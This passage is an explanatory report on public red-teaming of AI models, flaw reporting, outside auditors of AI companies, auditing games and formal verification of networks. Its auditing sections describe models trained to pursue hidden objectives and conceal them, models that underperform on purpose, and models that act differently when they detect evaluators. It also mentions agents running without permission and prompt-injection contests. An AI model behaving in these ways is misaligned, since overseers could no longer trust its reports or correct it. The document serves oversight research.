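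Suppose a tester asks 20 such questions and the true refusal rate is 95%. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so a single failure is no evidence against the claim. Four or more failures would happen by luck only about 1.6% of the time, so they would be fairly strong evidence against it. This assumes the tester didn't pick the questions because the model was likely to fail on them. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide attempts that had gone well for the model.

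A tester can still choose a narrow topic on which the model does badly. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks what should happen if a model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. The claim that it refuses 95% of toxic questions overall could still be true.

The prizewinner noticed that OLMo's model card didn't rule out legal advice. When asked to summarise a nonexistent Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill", OLMo called it H.B. 535 and described its contents. The report first had eight prompts of this kind, with statistics on how often each one worked, but the judges wanted 20 different prompts. With 12 more, it won the grand prize for best single submission. The Allen Institute responded by adding a warning about professional advice to the model card, but this doesn't stop the model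 from inventing laws.

The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so the model's developer was helping to judge reports about it. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions. This arrangement seems to have done little harm at DEF CON, where the organisers had deliberately made claims too ambitious to be true and wanted people to disprove them. A company with a product to sell might be harder to convince that its claims were false.

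The judges changed the rules during the event. Many participants sent in single prompts that got past the filter, so the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting examples and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People could mass-produce the $50 examples, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. This annoyed one security engineer, but he or she went on to document broader failures and earned $2,350 in all. The prizewinner also reports that submissions had to be in English from the second day because the judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean.

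While reading the reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reports were therefore partly about this setting.

### Judging by machine and by panel

| | Flow Jam and Paradox | DEF CON 2023 | DEF CON 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
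| People | Over 7,000 | 2,244 | 495 |
| Contributions | Over 50,000 solutions | 6,384 submissions | 200 reports |
| Judge | Game software, then a type-checker | Graders | Panel from the developer and its safety partner |
| What people had to show | Labels that break as few rules as possible | A conversation in which a model fails a set task | Evidence that contradicts the model card |
| Accepted | Unfinished solutions also count | 2,702 | No count published; $7,400 paid |

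A computer can check a bad colouring in a moment, but an expert has to spend time on a bad flaw report. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. To save time, they first checked whether a flaw was significant, and sent most reports back at that stage. In several others, the data didn't support the argument. Projects with a machine as judge have little need for a reputation system, but McGregor and colleagues recommend one for flaw reports, so that people with a good record get more of the judges' attention.

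But a type-checker can find only violations of rules already written down, and nobody had written a rule about legal advice for OLMo. A participant noticed that the card didn't rule out this use, and knew of a lawyer who had got into trouble by relying on ChatGPT. Members of the public may be most useful to AI auditors for finding gaps like this. Their reports also need judges who know the subject, and McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers who can't judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it.

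Developers also have to be able to use what people find. According to *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's plan for a third event, the first two got more people involved but produced findings in formats that were difficult for vendors to use at scale. Participants in the third would look for faults in evaluations, which are sets of prompts with code that checks the answers, so their findings would concern something developers can rerun.

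Another public exercise, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, ran online from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with new tasks each week. Participants attacked anonymous AI agents that had simulated tools, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States coordinated the judging, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a later competition on the same website, Gray Swan Arena. People hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during another task. The organisers gave the 13 models random names that differed for each participant, so that nobody could single out a particular company's model. With duplicates removed, 464 people held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is more than ten times as many submissions as at DEF CON in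 2023, from about a fifth as many people.

### Where to send a flaw report

Participants at DEF CON could walk up to the judges' table, but someone who finds a flaw at home first has to work out whom to tell. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues criticised AI flaw reporting as fragmented and argued for a broad definition of what people may report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that they ask for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three allow anonymous reports. It also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors, even though the same attack often works on several companies' models. Someone who wants to alert every affected company may therefore have to fill in a different form for each.

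Their own system, FLARE-AI, replaces these with a single form:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the system points to the proper authorities and takes no report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The form then shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. Six are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
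3. The system produces a report that both people and software can read. By default it keeps no copy.
4. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" software security. By mid-2026 they had a public demonstration of FLARE-AI, and several organisations had committed to receiving its reports, but they had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Recipients still have to judge the reports themselves, so they will have more to read if FLARE-AI makes reporting easier.

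### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security shows what can happen when finding flaws becomes cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. These are faults in ordinary programs, not in AI models. The company publishes a ledger of what it finds in open-source projects, and Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

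| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower number of fixes, 217, with only 15 new ones since early September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, explains the difference. VulnCheck counted entries that the ledger marks as "fixed", whereas Anthropic's 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier review by a VulnCheck researcher, gives Anthropic's September figure as 421. By Anthropic's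 measure, then, maintainers fixed about 208 more in two months, compared with 15 by VulnCheck's. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain its harsh tone.

There is a backlog on either count. In May, Anthropic reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes, according to a copy of its figures kept by Openwall (2026). The share fixed has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number reported and not fixed has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

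Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". To avoid this delay, the company sends some findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. It has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way. In October it opened a free scanning service that projects can join, described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers who accept unreviewed reports get them sooner but have to do the reviewing themselves.

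The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The confirmed findings include real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity.

Delay causes further waste. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. The ledger's duplicate count rose from 2 to about 1,700 between September and November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to others finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the duplicates were repeats of its own findings.

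The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are tired of private reports about minor problems. By VulnCheck's count, they had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Since 26 October, they have required everyone to report problems of low or medium severity in public posts, which attackers can also read.

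## Outside auditors of AI companies and tests of whether auditors find what is there

Participants at DEF CON could see only a model's replies. AI companies now give some outside auditors much more access, including to unreleased models and confidential documents. The companies choose these auditors and usually keep some control over what the auditors publish. Researchers have also begun to test auditors by planting faults in models and counting how many the auditors find.

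### What each level of assurance requires

Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor would need at each of their four assurance levels. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
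| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of training data and logs, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample, hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to look into anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
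| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors might conclude that in three weeks of work they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would also rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At level 3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors.

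Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies not only because of the risks of theft and internal use, but also because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as one step in a long automated task. Mathematicians don't have this problem, because a lemma stays true whatever they combine it with.

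Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. But the table shows what auditors would miss as plainly as what they would find.

### Who gets in

Much of the published work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and to confidential information on how staff use and monitor AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running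 without human knowledge or permission, but METR didn't think the agents could make them hard to shut down.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The METR team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

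OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the choice of assessors but judged that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Other auditors get less access. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's new models either. So even a government institute with experience of this work needs the companies' consent to test their models.

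### Who pays, and who edits

Anthropic is paying the first evaluator it embedded, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, and acknowledged in its announcement that this arrangement isn't how things should work. METR gets its money from other sources, and raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. AI companies still supply it with access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of a model. A well-funded evaluator can afford to lose a client, but it still can't examine a company that won't cooperate.

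METR acknowledges that this affected its pilot. Companies could leave at any point before they approved the release of their information, and nobody would be told. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The option to leave silently is a particular problem because readers can't tell whether a missing company never joined or left because it expected a bad result. Still, none of the four participants had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements.

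Publication rights were still in dispute in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence, but two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said the companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) summarises the companies' milder accounts in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not ask to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

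Two reviews of Anthropic show what these terms mean in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal risk report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's evaluators saw far more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

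Deeper access could plausibly lead to heavier redaction, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of Brady's 1983 paper had to trust his about the holdouts. METR has given some grounds for that trust by disagreeing with its host. In May METR (2026) wrote that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

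### What governments require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Some states have gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by an advocacy group that advised lawmakers, describes measures enacted in 2026:

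- Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and has rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results.
- California will set up a register of AI auditors, and nobody outside it may offer or carry out an AI audit. A companion law asks a state agency to convene groups that will draft standards.
- Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors. Legislators may have a bill in early 2027.

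A register could keep out incompetent or compliant auditors. Depending on how California defines an audit, it could also keep out volunteers. But a state has no proof kernel to check auditors' work, so it has more reason than the proof projects to consider who the auditors are.

### Why outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for letting auditors see more than a model's outputs. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will expose a problem. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned not to show it. Documents, code and training data help the auditor decide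 where to look.

A model's outputs can also mislead auditors. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models identical tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models don't, so an auditor reading their reasoning would no longer notice that they had.

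Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he worries that auditors who work in the same office as the staff and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them.

Companies have reason to be careful because a copy of a model's internals is very valuable, and Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading developers. Attackers also target auditors. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that they got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near misses. It sorts what companies tell it into six levels of confidentiality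 and limits who knows what.

Most of the proposed compromises let auditors use sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues suggested software that lets auditors test a model's internals but not download them, as well as secure rooms on company premises and contracts with penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues add a practice from company takeovers, in which a small "clean team" sees the secrets and reports only its conclusions. OpenMined, which builds software for this, has worked with Anthropic and the UK institute to test a technical version in which hardware keeps each side's material hidden from the other, though so far only on small systems. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

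Reuters' sources said that company employees might watch embedded evaluators at work, a precaution under discussion that could weaken the audits. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to work unobserved, because a company that sees the tests can prepare its next model for them.

### Four teams and a planted objective

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so nobody can say what share of them an audit found. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got round this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic study, by planting a fault themselves. It concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

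1. They wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models. One was that reward models like recipes to contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
2. They trained a language model on these documents, so that it "knew" about the biases.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to avoid admitting this.
4. They tested it on the other five, and it exploited those as well.

Step 4 matters because a model that had only picked up 47 odd habits would have had no reason to show five more. The model being tested seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

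Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

The successful teams noticed strange behaviour, such as the chocolate, and searched the training data for an explanation. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. A team could start with a feature related to reward models and find the training documents that activated it.

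The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from only one model and four teams. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The fourth team had neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the game can't show which mattered more. In follow-up work, the model's outputs did reveal its knowledge of the biases when people who already knew the answer had it write the user's side of a conversation. The researchers had trained it not to disclose this knowledge only in its usual role as the assistant.

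The game was also easier than a real audit would be because the training data contained documents that explicitly described the biases. A developer whose model picks up a bad objective by accident is unlikely to have such documents.

### AI agents as auditors

Human teams are expensive, and three days per model is a long time for a company with dozens of models. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested an AI agent with auditing tools on the same model with the planted objective. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

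If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. The figure may have been lower than that because somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among as many as nine wrong ones. Lean checked which proofs were correct in the Equational Theories Project, but an auditing agent's conclusion comes without a proof that a machine can check, so each extra attempt also produces another report to assess.

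Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. None of the models admits to its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools.

The most useful tools had other AI models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. These tools need only the model's outputs, so their success is some evidence that access to a model's internals is not what helps auditors most. It may also mean that today's agents are poor at using that access.

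Models were much easier to audit when the researchers had planted a behaviour using made-up documents than when they had used examples of the behaviour. Training a model harder against confessing also made it more difficult for the agent to audit. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted, and the 2025 model, which learned from documents, may have been one of the easier kind.

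### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models have something to find, so they can't be used to measure how often an agent would accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that included sound models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on a test than they could. The other team could not reliably tell which ones.

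Reading the models' outputs didn't expose the dishonest ones because they imitated a weaker model well. Examining the models' internals was more promising, though the first team had trained the models to behave in ways that confused this method too. Training the models a little on the test itself worked best, and a single correct example was enough to bring out the hidden ability. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of cheating would have wrongly accused some of them.

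False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 models have a hidden objective, and an auditor detects 8 of them but also flags 10% of the 190 sound ones. That makes 19 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the 27 accusations are right. A company could reasonably ask for more evidence before withdrawing a product, and the auditor would need a way to confirm each finding.

### Flaws that nobody planted

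Software engineers sometimes plant errors in a program to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 8 of 10 planted errors and also 20 real ones, they may guess that they have found 80% of the real errors, which would mean 25 in all and 5 remaining. This estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers find real errors half as often, they have found only 40% of them, so there are 50 in all and 30 remain.

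Auditors of AI models have little basis for choosing between such figures. Testers can only plant faults they have thought of, and a real fault may be of a kind nobody has imagined. Participants in a planted test also know there is probably something to find, while a real auditor may stop expecting to find anything after a few weeks.

When auditors are tested on planted faults, a failure is more informative than a success. A team that misses a planted fault gives readers little reason to trust its clean report on a real model of the same kind. Finding the fault makes such a report more trustworthy, but nobody can say by how much. Planted faults are better suited to comparing auditors, tools and kinds of access than to measuring how far to trust a clean report, since everyone is tested on the same models.

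There is some direct evidence that outsiders, when companies let them in, find faults in systems the companies rely on. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October another METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks and with a similar result. Nobody knows how many faults the attackers missed, which is something a test with planted faults can measure.

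Auditing is hardest when a model behaves well because it has detected the auditor. Chiodo thinks auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that having people read random samples of real use would be enough, since they would learn of a new problem only after it had happened.

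## Evidence about an AI model that a stranger can check

When METR judges that a company's models carry little risk, readers have to trust its account of evidence they can't see. But some claims about AI models now come with certificates that a stranger can check. These claims cover how small networks behave, whether a company ran a stated test on a stated model, and what the ordinary software around a model allows it to do.

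### Proving what a network does

A neural network is a long formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights and adds the results, and many units then replace a negative total with 0. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried.

An example is a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units. Unit P computes max(0, x), unit Q computes max(0, −x), and the output is P + Q. The claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

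1. Bound the whole region. P and Q can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, so their sum is at most 2. This doesn't prove the claim.
2. Split the region at x = 0.
3. For x from −1 to 0, P is always 0 and Q is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.
4. For x from 0 to 1, Q is always 0 and P is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1.

The claim therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. Step 1 failed because it ignored that P and Q depend on the same x and can't both be large. Solovyev's program for Flyspeck cut regions into boxes for much the same reason. Leading verifiers avoid many cuts by using sloping lines as bounds instead of plain ranges. But every unit that might be either zero or positive may need a split, so in the worst case 300 such units lead to 2^300 regions.

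Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eleven teams entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted a year earlier. These are some of the 2026 problems:

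| Network | Parameters (mostly weights) | What a verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | Ten rules about its advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformer | up to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
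| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label if some or all of its pixels change slightly |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its success rate is high partly because the people who propose problems choose ones that might be solved within minutes. Most of the image problems also cover only small changes to a single picture. One classifier in the competition, trained specifically to make such proofs possible, labels 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the test pictures that the label stays correct under every change of up to 8/255 in the colour values.

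The sentence classifier is the closest thing in the competition to a chatbot. One version detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its input is 30 numbers that a larger language model computes from the sentence. The proof doesn't cover that larger model, or a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box of input values.

Verifying a whole language model is harder partly because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 texts that are ten pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that only sends inputs and reads outputs may have to try all of them. To avoid this, it needs both access to the model's internals and an exact description of the relevant texts, such as a formal grammar, but nobody has a grammar for "requests for help with a crime". Designers could instead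 build a model whose output changes only slowly as its input changes, but the same paper argues that this would weaken the sharp shifts of attention that language models need.

### When the verifier says "holds"

If a verifier finds an input that breaks a rule, anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. A verdict that the rule holds is harder to check. The competition counts it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a mistake that every tool makes goes unnoticed.

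Verifiers do make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early prototype whose last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers much as planted flaws test auditors. It hid counterexamples where the usual searches would miss them and exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

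A verifier can remedy this problem by writing out a proof that a simpler program can check. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the proof is a tree of splits. Each branch ends in a set of multipliers, the same kind of certificate that Flyspeck used for its linear programs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a checker for these proofs, written in Imandra, a language with its own theorem prover, and proves properties of the checker itself.

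The difficulty is the size of the proofs, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls extremely large. The paper describes a method that shrinks them by 37% to 82% on average. Some proofs may be long whatever the method. A short proof for every true "holds" verdict may be impossible, and would settle an open question in complexity theory, whether NP equals coNP. The competition's organisers list proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

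Checkable proofs matter more now that AI writes verifiers. Two people spent two months building Vibecheck with Claude Code, and it came second in 2026, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded wrong answers. If it produced checkable proofs, anyone could verify its results regardless of who or what wrote it.

A correct proof can still be about the wrong network. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier, and each conversion can change something, such as how the network pads a short input. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent such mismatches by defining the network once, in Lean. The same definition is used to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates from outside verifiers. It can also represent rounding, which matters because a proof about exact numbers doesn't automatically apply to a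 computer that rounds its results.

TorchLean defines the attention layers used in language models, but these definitions do not by themselves prove anything about a model. The proofs also do not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). George and colleagues explicitly mark this boundary, so a reader can see that the GPU code is part of the trusted base.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

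A different line of work starts from an explanation of how a particular model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. To find a proof that takes less computation, the researchers worked out what the models had learned. A model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

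This led to 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. One uses the fact that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. This proof takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than trying every input, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. A shorter proof, which relies on more of the explanation, takes 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2%. Some of the other short proofs guarantee almost no accuracy.

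The guarantees weaken because no explanation is complete. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. If the leftover error is 0.01 and each of ten layers could double it, the proof must allow for an error of more than 10, even if the errors cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation.

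These theorems also concern only average accuracy, and a guarantee of 95.3% leaves room for nearly 790,000 wrong answers.

Someone had to write each of those proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity in many layers into shared features. The paper tests this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but accumulated error made the bound for the full model useless. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the narrower goal of showing that a finding about one input also holds for nearby inputs. It reports certificates of this for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019.

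### Proving that a test took place

A company may claim that its model scored 90% on a public test but refuse to release the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets it show that a calculation used secret numbers correctly without revealing them. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how this works for a test:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its weights, which commits it to one version of the model.
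2. Software translates the model's calculation into a long list of equations.
3. The company runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that weights with this fingerprint gave this answer.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score.
5. A customer who later suspects that the company has switched models can demand a proof that the same weights produced a particular answer.

Checking a proof is fast, but producing one took a lot of computing in 2024. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes to produce and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking it took under three seconds. Each token (word piece) a model writes needs its own proof, so proving a 200-token answer would have taken over six days of computing, although many machines could have shared the work.

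Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof for 200 tokens takes three to five seconds on one GPU. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. The same comparison lists a similar time per active parameter for FlashProve on a much larger model, and FlashProve does keep the weights secret, at least for texts of about 1,000 tokens.

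A company can save time by proving only part of a model's run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to every intermediate value in the run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. But the checker sees only a sample of the values, so tampering elsewhere could go unnoticed.

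Brundage and colleagues would also like proofs about training, because accounting for a company's computing power could rule out large hidden models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports progress on such proofs, taking about 131 seconds to prove a 512-token challenge on a 13-billion-parameter model. Training runs cover trillions of tokens, so challenges of that size can only sample them.

Anyone who accepts a zero-knowledge proof must trust the cryptography and the software that turns the model into equations. South and colleagues' system also depends on a shared setup file, which can be trusted only if at least one of the people who made it destroyed the secret numbers they used to make it.

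### Running the test in sealed hardware

Some processors can set up an enclave, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement of which program it loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to audit AI models. If the model is too big, the enclave first makes a compressed copy and signs a record linking the two. The company and the auditor then each check the enclave's signature and send in their material encrypted, so the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers also use the model through an enclave, and each answer comes with a signature linking it to the audited model.

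Their prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost about 48 times as much and was about 100 times slower. (The paper's headline cost factor of 21.7 matches an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Much of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, and the researchers expect the factor to fall to about five with suitable GPUs.

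Compression also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test, from 58.9% of questions correct to 51.4%. If a company has the compressed model audited and then sells the full one, the signed score comes from a somewhat different model.

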